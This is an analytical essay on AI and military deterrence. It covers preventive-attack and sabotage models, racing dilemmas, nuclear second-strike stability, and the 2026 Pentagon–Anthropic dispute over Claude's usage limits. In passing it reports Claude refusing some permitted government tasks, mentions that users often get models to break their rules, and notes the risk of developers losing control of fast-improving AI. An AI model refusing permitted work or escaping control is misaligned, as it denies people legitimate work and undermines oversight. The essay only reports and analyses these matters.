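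More punishment can restore deterrence. If the United States raises the rival's losses from war from 30 to 35, war is worth 35 − 35 = 0 to the rival, and it accepts the terms worth 3. But deterrence would fail again if the rival came to expect terms worth less than 0, for instance because it feared for its government's survival.

A real rival would also be unsure whether the United States would ever become dominant. If it puts the probability of ending up with the bad terms at d, waiting is worth

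10 × (1 − d) + 3 × d = 10 − 7d.

This falls below 5, the original value of war, only when d is above 71 percent. But if the rival thought domination would destroy its government and valued that outcome at −40, waiting would be worth 10 − 50d, and war would be the better choice whenever d was above 10 percent. The risk of an attack therefore depends as much on what the rival thinks a dominant America would do to it as on how likely it thinks American dominance is.

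Sabotage is a third option for the rival. Suppose the rival expects terms worth 3 if it does nothing. A covert operation would reduce its payoff by 1 and have an even chance of stopping the project, which would restore a peace worth 10. Sabotage is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 5.5, slightly more than war. If better security cut the chance of success to 20 percent, sabotage would be worth only 3.4, and the rival would choose war. This risk of war is the best argument for leaving AI projects somewhat exposed to sabotage.

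Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, gives nearly the opposite advice in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He describes three ways to avert attacks on AI projects: hardening, concealing and backing up the facilities so that attacks look unlikely to succeed; threatening retaliation; and reassuring the rival. Hardening is safer if it also protects against open attack. In the example, if it cut the rival's chance of winning a war from 0.35 to 0.32, war would be worth 2 to the rival, which would no longer prefer it to accepting the terms. Retaliation is harder to threaten credibly because the victim of a cyberattack or an assassination may not be able to prove who did it.

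### Gradual progress and decisive strategic advantage

All this assumes that AI could give one country a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it dominate even nuclear powers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes how people who expect this think it would happen. AI would first take over AI research, so the leader's advantage would start to grow by itself. The leader would then use its AI to design and produce new weapons, and finally disarm its opponents with little loss to itself or force them to shut down their own AI programs.

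Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a small lead would give a country a decisive advantage. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the best people across all kinds of mental work.) They picture AI advancing through numbered levels, where a country at level 30 might easily defeat one at level 15 but gain no decisive advantage over one at level 29. If progress is gradual, each level is only slightly better than the last, so a rival a few months behind is never helpless.

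Even a large lead might be hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies' security is generally thought to be at 2 or 3 on a scale of 1 to 5, where 5 means protection against the most determined efforts of a well-resourced state. A government that was falling behind could steal the leader's model weights. It might also have more drones and other weapons, which the leader could not match until its manufacturing caught up with its AI.

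These arguments are convincing for the present, when estimates put China about half a year behind. They would be weaker if automated research let the leader make years of progress in a few months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the faster AI improves, the more likely its developers are to lose control of it, in which case no country would have the advantage.

### AI and second-strike forces

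Neither a growing lead in AI nor better conventional weapons would give a country power over a nuclear-armed rival that could still retaliate. To prevent retaliation, AI would have to help find the rival's missiles and submarines, shoot down whatever survived a first strike, or block the order to fire.

Submarines are the hardest to find. AI could search large amounts of sensor data for faint traces of them, and Generous and colleagues list identifying undersea vehicles as one of the problems on which AI agents could cheaply try thousands of ideas. A promising method would still need trials at sea against crews who were trying to hide. The United States tracked Soviet submarines in the 1960s, which shows that tracking is possible, at least while the method stays secret. An attacker would also have to find every submarine at about the same time. If a rival had four at sea and the attacker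 had a 90 percent chance of destroying each one, it would destroy all four only about 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴).

Missile defense raises a similar problem. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, suggests that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Suppose a rival has 200 warheads, a first strike destroys 95 percent of them, and interceptors stop 80 percent of the rest. On average, two warheads still get through. If the warheads' fates are independent, the chance that none gets through is about 13 percent. To raise that to 90 percent, the attacker would have to cut each warhead's chance of surviving both the strike and the interceptors to about one in 1,900.

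An attack on command systems could disable many weapons at once, without having to destroy each one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think fast autonomous weapons might destroy command centers before anyone could respond. A model like Mythos might also find flaws in the command systems' software. But AISI's published tests used simulated networks without active defenders, which are poor models of a nuclear command system. Even in wars involving the leading cyber powers, few cyberattacks have done severe damage.

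Fearon, writing in the same collection as Mueller, concludes that AI will not make a disarming first strike reliable or provide a perfect defense. A first strike would be extremely complicated, and the attacker could never test it under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its forces at random, disconnect important systems from outside networks, and find other ways to deliver its warheads. He thinks AI is more likely to help small groups obtain weapons of mass destruction.

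His argument seems sound as long as the defender has time to react, but Generous and colleagues are less confident that it would. Construction of the first *Columbia*-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is meant to serve until late in the century. Even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. If AI greatly sped up the search for weaknesses in a country's forces, the country might not be able to fix them fast enough. Generous and colleagues suggest preparing a wider variety of ways to retaliate, including some that the United States developed but never deployed, though this could start an arms race.

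A government might also wrongly believe that its deterrent was about to fail. *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018) describes an early RAND warning that AI's main nuclear danger was that it could encourage people to take apocalyptic risks. A country that thought its submarines were no longer hidden might put its other missiles on higher alert, which would give its officers less time to recognize a false alarm.

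### Racing and the security dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that, under those assumptions, racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating. A rival that saw the United States getting close would have reason to risk a limited war, for example by attacking data centers with conventional weapons in the hope that Washington would not respond with nuclear ones.

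They find only three circumstances in which the leader would be fairly safe from attack. Its rivals might not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race. They might not know how close the leader was to winning, but electricity use, supply chains and researchers' movements would make a huge project hard to hide. Or they might expect to win themselves, but then the race would be too close for anyone to spend time on safety. Keeping spies out would stop rivals from using them to keep pace, but it might also lead rivals to attack the project.

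As evidence, Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about such a race in which countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is suggestive at best, because the players were not risking real cities. Katzke and Futerman also warn that a race would make the winner more likely to lose control of its AI, and that the few people who controlled the AI could overthrow their own democracy.

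Katzke and Futerman direct part of their criticism at Amodei, quoting his call for military superiority and his hope for an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies would permanently hold the advantage. For Russian leaders, 1991 was the year the Soviet state collapsed, and Chinese leaders have studied that collapse closely to avoid repeating it. Katzke and Futerman argue that such language gives both governments clear reason to fear for their security. The result is a security dilemma, in which a lead intended to protect democracies makes a preventive attack on them more likely.

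Amodei could reply that China would pursue military AI whatever he wrote, but that is a better reason to match China than to outclass it. The objection is also weaker for some kinds of military AI than for others. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that the United States can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Guidance software for Taiwan's drones, for example, would threaten an invasion fleet but not the survival of the Chinese state.

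Aschenbrenner's plan shows how hard the dilemma is to escape. He would wait until the United States was clearly going to win, then offer China a share of the benefits and a guarantee of noninterference in its affairs, hoping to avoid a last-ditch attack. But the commitment problem would make the guarantee hardest for China to believe at that point, when China would also have little time left to act.

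Critics of racing disagree about how tempting it is to race. The table shows one country's payoffs in two of their models, where higher numbers are better.

| Outcome for one country | Katzke and Futerman | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 10 | 3 |
| It races alone | 2 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| Only the other races | 0 | 0 |

In Katzke and Futerman's model, a country does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. If q is that chance, restraint is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q). This result depends on their view that winning the race alone would be worth only a fifth as much as mutual restraint.

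Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate winning alone as highly as mutual restraint. With their numbers, racing is never worse than holding back. Both give 3 if the other country holds back, and if it races, racing gives 1 and holding back gives 0. Their case against racing therefore depends on their claim that racing makes the other country more likely to race. If it made the other country certain to race, racing would be worth 1, and holding back would be better as long as it gave more than a one-in-three chance that the other country would hold back too. They caution that only the order of the payoffs matters, so this threshold is illustrative. They also cite a 2025 finding that neither China's rhetoric nor its spending showed that it was then racing to AGI.

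### Whether mutual sabotage would work

MAIM requires AI progress to be fast enough to frighten governments but slow enough for them to interrupt. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage when the two are probably only months apart. If they are right, sabotage may never look necessary. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a small lead into an enormous one. But another critic, David Abecassis, thinks the recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years.

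Detecting when a rival crosses the red line could be harder still. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM's proponents underestimate how hard it is to reliably observe a rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at fully autonomous AI research, but labs can approach it gradually by giving AI more of the work. In satellite images, a data center running automated AI research looks much like one used to answer customers' questions.

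Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat need not be precise. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to very destructive cyberattacks on critical infrastructure without saying how destructive an attack would have to be, and nobody has yet taken down the American power grid. The analogy is imperfect because everyone would notice if the grid failed, whereas a government that bombed a data center because it suspected an intelligence recursion might later find out it was wrong, or never find out whether it was right.

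Sabotage may also fail to deter. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND point out that a state that obeys the threat loses its AI program, and would lose about the same if it defied the threat and the sabotage succeeded, so it might as well try. Suppose abandoning the program is worth 0, completing it is worth 100, and successful sabotage means a loss of 20 in destroyed equipment and wasted effort. The threat works only if the state thinks sabotage has more than a five in six (about 83 percent) chance of success, because at five in six its expected gain from continuing (100 × 1/6) equals its expected loss (20 × 5/6). If sabotage caused no extra loss, the threat would never work.

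This is a serious problem for MAIM as a deterrent, but less so if the aim is only to slow a rival down. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat would still make the rival spend resources on protection and steer it toward less risky methods, and that the rival would expose its intentions if it refused all negotiation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that a delay could be useful. But if AI helps companies secure their networks, covert sabotage may stop working, and only missiles would be left. Better algorithms and chips might also make huge data centers unnecessary, and then there would be no obvious target.

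Governments have usually tolerated a rival's growing power, which gives some reason to doubt that they would attack at all. The United States let the Soviet Union build a bomb, and the Soviet Union did not attack NATO before NATO's precision weapons arrived. American attacks on Iran's nuclear program are an exception, but Iran, unlike the United States, China and Russia, could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors, who think preventive conflict is likely, at one extreme and Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the other.

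The historical record is less reassuring if AI shifts power faster than earlier weapons did. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, considers two motives for war: securing the advantages of AGI and denying them to a rival. Both depend on leaders believing that AGI would transform the balance of power. Discussing related RAND research in *Import AI 430* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that the AI race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. It is therefore not obvious, in his view, that experts should persuade policymakers to believe in it, though keeping them uninformed also seems crazy.

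This trap is also a problem for the deterrence argument, because the belief condition requires a rival's leaders to take American AI seriously. Leaders who believe it would sink an invasion fleet have a reason to leave Taiwan alone, but they also have a reason to attack the data centers if they believe it will soon make America dominant.

In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty about what each side has achieved. A faster, more open race might therefore be safer, since governments would spend less time guessing. Her co-author Miles Brundage objects that speed leads companies and governments to neglect safety and security. Openness without speed would address both concerns, but a country that fears sabotage has good reason to keep its projects secret.

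### Reassurance

The United States could also try to make waiting more attractive to its rivals by persuading them that it would not use a decisive advantage to destroy them. Patell and Guest call this strategy restraint. It could also serve American interests, since the United States would gain from avoiding a preventive war even if it expected to win one. At times during the Cold War, the United States likewise designed its nuclear forces more for stability than for victory.

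Complete reassurance is probably impossible, but partial reassurance may be enough. Patell and Guest observe that a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get one, or that the United States would use it to destroy anybody. In the earlier example, the rival attacks if it puts the chance of the bad terms above 71 percent. If it is 90 percent sure of each claim, the combined chance is 73 percent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and it attacks. If reassurance cuts its confidence in only the last claim to 80 percent, the combined chance is 65 percent, and it waits. But if it valued domination at −40, the combined chance would have to fall below 10 percent, which would take far more than a slightly better American reputation.

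Most ordinary signals would help little. A one-time sacrifice proves nothing about a country's intentions, because a country planning to dominate others has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive attack and would make the same sacrifice. A public promise puts the country's reputation at stake, but a dominant country might no longer need a good reputation. It could also get new leaders, or power could change the current ones. Patell and Guest think it more promising for the United States to put assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its promise. However, the assets would have to be worth more than domination, and AI could create so much wealth that today's fortunes would be small in comparison.

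Diplomatic statements alone are weak evidence of a country's intentions, but regular meetings can show whether the other side is becoming alarmed. Labs could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. This would send only a weak signal, because developers can rewrite such documents and users often get models to break the rules.

A lab's defense work could make it harder to reassure Beijing. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, as a sign of American state power, although a private company had built it. Refusing military contracts might therefore reassure Beijing only slightly, but accepting them would confirm what Chinese analysts already suspected, unless the contracts clearly limited what the armed forces could do with the lab's models.

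The strongest form of reassurance would make domination technically impossible. Researchers have proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, mechanisms built into AI chips that would enforce agreed limits on how the chips are used. FlexHEGs could, in principle, prevent anyone from training a model with certain dangerous abilities. Their designers think the technology could take several more years to develop. Even then, a model that could not design weapons might help with physics or biology research that led to them.

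A rival would also have to check that the limits were in place. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the RAND collection, disagree because military and civilian AI are often the same technology. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to examine a country's economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military systems recognizable, for instance by using distinct hardware. Vaynman and Volpe's view fits current practice better, since labs build their most capable models largely to sell to ordinary customers. A rival would also want proof that no secret data center was using chips without the guarantees, which might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States.

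Other proposals require less of the rival. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats to attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to strengthen its AI infrastructure and prepare to counter new enemy capabilities, whoever develops AGI first. A country confident that it could survive coming second would have less reason to attack the leader. The uncomfortable implication for American policy is that China would be less likely to start a preventive war if its own nuclear forces and computer networks were also hard to disable.

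## The Pentagon's break with Anthropic and the need for frontier labs

Most of the earlier cases offer little evidence on the need condition, because the American government either owned the weapons or bought them from contractors that were glad to sell. In 2026 the Pentagon tried to drop one of its existing suppliers, the frontier lab Anthropic. The dispute is probably the best available test of how much armed forces depend on such labs, and it also offers some evidence on absorption. It can't show whether Chinese leaders now think more or less highly of American AI, and the litigation is not over.

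### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, and that July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work was looser than the one for ordinary customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the policy allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

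In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, citing the *New York Times*, reports that Anthropic cut 25 pages of restrictions to two conditions. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

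The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore mainly about who may set limits, and the Pentagon had a serious argument on that point. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told the court that Anthropic's leaders had offered to make exceptions to one of the limits if the Pentagon called the company in real time. No commander would want to have to make that call during a missile attack. However, the district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

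Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael told CNBC in November 2026 that Anthropic's terms forbade battle management and weapons development. His account doesn't match the court record, in which only two, much narrower restrictions remained in dispute by early 2026. He may have had older terms in mind.

### From the ultimatum to the courts

On February 24 Defense Secretary Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", but that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk and shut it out of defense work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to obtain Claude without the limits. Shutting Anthropic out made sense only if the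 Pentagon could manage without it, in which case the Pentagon had no reason to compel the company.

Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and made it formal on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

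Hegseth had relied on two laws, so two courts reviewed his decision. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation in March and struck it down on August 27. She ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a supplier without bad motives can still be a risk if it could manipulate a product to deny its function. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as covering deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of limits on the use of its product.

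On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on November 18. The request appears to be still pending in December. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Other federal agencies can still use it under this ruling, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

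It is less clear whether Anthropic lost its own contracts. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in a database of court cases, says the Pentagon canceled them after the designation, but government lawyers argued in the California case that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts.

### Claude in military operations

The most authoritative statement about Claude's use in operations is also the vaguest. The appeals court wrote in an April order that the Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026).

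Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian article relaying Al Jazeera, says American forces reportedly used Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026. The court papers support this indirectly. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and Anthropic submitted press reports that it had raised concerns with Palantir about the Maduro operation. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. Claude therefore probably played a part, but the evidence doesn't show how large it was.

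According to Freedom Bunker, CNBC reported that the Pentagon also used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran, even after the talks had collapsed. That suggests the models were useful, but the phase-out period allowed the Pentagon to keep using them anyway. Officials' figure of more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the war applies to Maven as a whole, so it doesn't show what Claude contributed or whether another model could have done the same work.

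### How hard it was to switch

Civilian offices dropped Claude easily because an employee who uses a chatbot to draft memos loses little by switching to another. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within a week. One company moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competing model.

The armed forces needed more time to remove Anthropic's products. In mid-July the Air Force wrote to many large contractors that their software for weapons and control systems had to be free of those products by September 1, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), apparently a reprint of the *New York Times* report. In a March 5 memo, the Pentagon's chief information officer had ordered the products removed within 180 days, a period that ended on that date. Within a month of writing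 to the contractors, the Air Force told them they could ignore the instruction for now.

The reversal suggests that removing Claude was harder than the Pentagon had expected, but officials may instead have been waiting for the courts, since the new guidance could change again with the outcome of the litigation. Trade associations gave better evidence of difficulty when they told the California court that their members had to reengineer products they sold to the government. By November 20, Michael was saying that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities" or in its supply chain. If he is right, the change took less than nine months.

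Other labs made the break possible by giving the Pentagon substitutes for Anthropic. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break, and ChatGPT and Grok have since joined GenAI.mil. In a memo to employees that the press later published, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater".

Deploying a replacement model takes longer than signing a contract with its supplier. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before clearing it for classified projects, and it took more than six months to put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil after announcing it. A Pentagon official said the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release, but that speed is probably realistic only for a supplier that already has the approvals and connections.

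The harm from losing a lab therefore depends on how soon another can replace it. The earlier estimate of a three-month setback assumed that the next-best lab could take over at once. If that lab first needs 18 months of vetting, and the old model can stay in use for only six, the armed forces will go a year without a comparable model.

### The remark about unilateral disarmament

The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, kept using Anthropic's technology throughout the break. It has been testing Mythos on American military networks and using it to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones, according to Hindustan Times. Senior NSA officials argued that finding and fixing flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder without it. A recently departed senior official said ending its use would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

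The NSA kept Mythos despite the embarrassment to the Pentagon, which supports the official's point better than the phrase itself does. Even Michael treated Mythos as an exception, calling it "a separate national security moment" in May and saying the whole government was dealing with it.

Still, "disarmament" is too strong a word. Without Mythos, the NSA would have kept its hackers, its existing tools and its knowledge of foreign networks. Some of the tests were meant to show whether Mythos could break into highly protected foreign networks, so nobody yet knew how much the agency would lose without it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has similar cyber abilities, and OpenAI had already agreed to work with the Pentagon.

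The remark is more convincing as a warning about delay. If AI cyber abilities double every 4.7 months, as the AI Security Institute estimated in February, they grow about 2.4 times in six months. An agency that spent six months changing suppliers without updating its old model would finish with a model less than half as capable as the newest. It could catch up afterward, but not in time for a crisis that began during those six months. The NSA never had to change suppliers, so the dispute is not evidence of how long that would have taken.

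### Which capabilities need a frontier model

Whether armed forces need frontier labs also depends on what they want to do. The table covers eight capabilities that could help deter an attack. Armed forces publish little about the models they use, so the entries are judgments based partly on the earlier cases.

| Capability | What does the work now | Would a specialized, older or open-weight model serve? | What a frontier model adds |
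|---|---|---|---|
| Drone guidance | Small image-recognition models or radar seekers on the drone | Yes | Help with writing and testing the software |
| Image recognition | Specialized models trained on military images | Mostly | Searches in ordinary language, descriptions of unfamiliar objects |
| Intelligence fusion | Software that combines data, with general-purpose models to read and summarize | For much of the work | Better judgment over long, conflicting reports |
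| Planning and logistics | Staff officers and optimization software, with chatbots for drafting | Mostly | Agents that compare many plans and carry out long tasks |
| Cyber operations | Specialists, increasingly with frontier models | Partly | Flaws that weaker models miss, found sooner |
| Missile defense | Radar, tracking and fire-control software | Yes | Help with design, simulation and software security |
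| Submarine detection | Sonar processing and specialized pattern recognition | Probably | New detection methods to test |
| Weapons research | Engineers, physics simulations and specialized models | Partly | Possibly much faster research |

Frontier models are least useful during a battle for drones and missile defenses, which have to react too quickly to wait for an answer. A drone flying at 100 km/h would travel about 56 meters during a two-second wait, and a ballistic missile's warhead moving at 3 km a second would travel 15 km in five seconds. A frontier model is also far too large to run on a cheap drone's computer, and a drone that has lost its radio link can't reach one in a data center. A small model trained on the right images should also be better than a large general-purpose one at distinguishing a troop transport from a decoy.

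This matters for missile defense because officials often speak of AI as if it were a single technology. According to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it*, AI is critical to the Golden Dome, President Trump's planned space-based missile shield, which many experts consider fanciful. Tracking software may be critical to the shield even if nothing a frontier lab sells is.

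Image recognition depends heavily on data. Maven's algorithms predate today's frontier models, and more pictures taken in bad weather would probably improve them more than a general-purpose model would. A frontier model could still let an analyst ask for "trucks that were not here yesterday" without waiting for someone to train a new detector.

General-purpose models are useful for intelligence fusion, planning and logistics because the work involves tasks as varied as reading reports, writing software and comparing options. But an older model, or an open-weight one if the Pentagon could find one it trusted, may be good enough for much of this work.

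A current model matters most in cyber operations because attackers and defenders are competing to find the same flaws. A side whose model finds a flaw a month earlier has a month to repair or exploit it. A current model matters less for summarizing reports, where using a slightly worse one only makes the summaries slightly worse.

Submarine detection and weapons research are the hardest to judge. A specialized model would probably do the listening for submarines, but a frontier model might help invent that model by testing many ideas cheaply, as Generous and colleagues suggest. A frontier model might also help invent new materials, sensors and missiles, although engineers would still have to build and test them.

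A frontier model can also contribute to a weapon without being part of it. In the California case, the Justice Department said the designation at issue there would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The surviving designation lets the Pentagon be stricter. But if programmers are the main users, a contractor can replace one lab's coding tool with another's without redesigning the weapon.

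Once engineers have developed the weapons, the plan to defend Taiwan with drones, mines and missiles thus needs frontier models least. Cyber operations need them most, but their effect on an invasion is also the hardest for Beijing, or anyone else, to estimate.

### Four claims about need

People who say that armed forces need frontier labs may mean that the forces need some frontier model, the best one, a lab's active help, or every lab. The dispute supports these four claims to very different degrees.

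The Pentagon replaced Claude with other frontier models and apparently never considered doing without them. This is consistent with a need for some frontier model, but it mainly shows that officials want such models. A test of need would compare units using frontier models with units using older or open ones, and the dispute produced no such comparison. The case for need is good in cyber operations, plausible in research, and weak for weapons that guide themselves.

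The claim that armed forces need the best model has little support outside cyber operations. Hegseth praised Claude's capabilities at the same meeting where he threatened to ban it. He evidently valued full control over a model more than any advantage Claude had over its competitors. The NSA made the opposite choice about Mythos, probably because a small difference in capability matters more in the agency's work.

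The evidence is strongest that the government needs a lab's active help. Anthropic built separate models for national security users, and half a dozen of its engineers reportedly worked inside the NSA. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude in 2025, the model refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Anthropic can't patch Claude like ordinary software, so it has to train a replacement model, which the Pentagon and cloud providers then test. President Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it failed to help during the phase-out, even as he announced that the government didn't need the company.

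The appeals court also assumed that the Pentagon would keep depending on the labs that train its AI systems. The majority accepted that the Pentagon needs new versions of those systems and that whoever trains the new versions can shape what they do. If the armed forces could buy a model once and keep it, Anthropic's control over later versions would have mattered much less. Other companies can provide some of the help, however. Palantir can connect a model to military data, and cloud companies can run it on classified networks.

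The claim that armed forces need every lab is the weakest, because the Pentagon excluded one and carried on. Having several is still useful. If three approved labs each had a 10 percent chance of withdrawing in a given year, and decided independently, the chance of losing all three would be only 0.1 percent. But their decisions might not be independent, and the Pentagon could lose several suppliers at once if the same objections spread through all the labs. According to Clearinghouse, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Protests by Google's employees also made that company reluctant to continue with Maven in 2018.

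The case that the armed forces need frontier labs is stronger for the labs as a group than for any one of them. If every lab refused to work with the armed forces, they would probably lose months of progress in cyber operations and much of the help they need to use general-purpose models. When Anthropic left, they mostly had to spend time and money changing suppliers.

### Limits on use and deterrence

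A supplier's limits could weaken deterrence if they led a rival to think that the AI would be unavailable in a war. In the first section's example, AI cuts the rival's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.35, and the rival keeps the peace if it puts its chance below 0.4. If it thinks with probability w that the defender will have to fight without the AI, it estimates its chance at

0.35 + 0.15w.

This stays below 0.4 only if w is less than one-third. A rival would need quite serious doubts about the supplier to change its decision here. Much smaller doubts would be enough if the AI had barely been deterring it.

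Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude gave a rival little reason to doubt that the model would work in a war, because the limits existed only in a contract. The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's requests to Claude and can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. A Chinese commander therefore could not have counted on Claude to stop working on the first day of an invasion.

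Government lawyers eventually gave up that argument and said that Anthropic might build its preferences into a later version. Bot Mutiny reports that the appeals court thought this fear reasonable, writing that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority also cited occasions when Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic later resolved those refusals. A refusal in the middle of a crisis could do harm, but the Pentagon can test a new version before relying on it and keep using the old one while it looks for another supplier.

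A ban on mass surveillance of Americans has no obvious effect on a foreign government's chance of winning a war, but a ban on lethal autonomous warfare could have one, since jamming over the Taiwan Strait would force drones to finish their attacks without a pilot. Those drones don't need Claude to recognize a ship, but the ban would hurt the military more if a frontier model turned out to be the best way to direct a swarm of thousands. Even then, using Claude might reduce the number of ships the swarm hit if Amodei is right that it is not reliable enough.

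Clear limits in a contract might have reassured Beijing slightly, which would help with restraint. But the Pentagon has now punished a supplier for insisting on such limits, so Beijing has little reason to trust the next contract that includes them.

A lab might accept defense work partly to influence how the armed forces use its models. Anthropic tried this and lost the work, while its competitors stayed. OpenAI's agreement reportedly included some safeguards, so a supplier may still have some influence, but it has less when the Pentagon can replace it. In her dissent, Judge Henderson warned that Anthropic's successor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being officially declared a threat to national security too. Some labs may decide it is safest to avoid defense work altogether.
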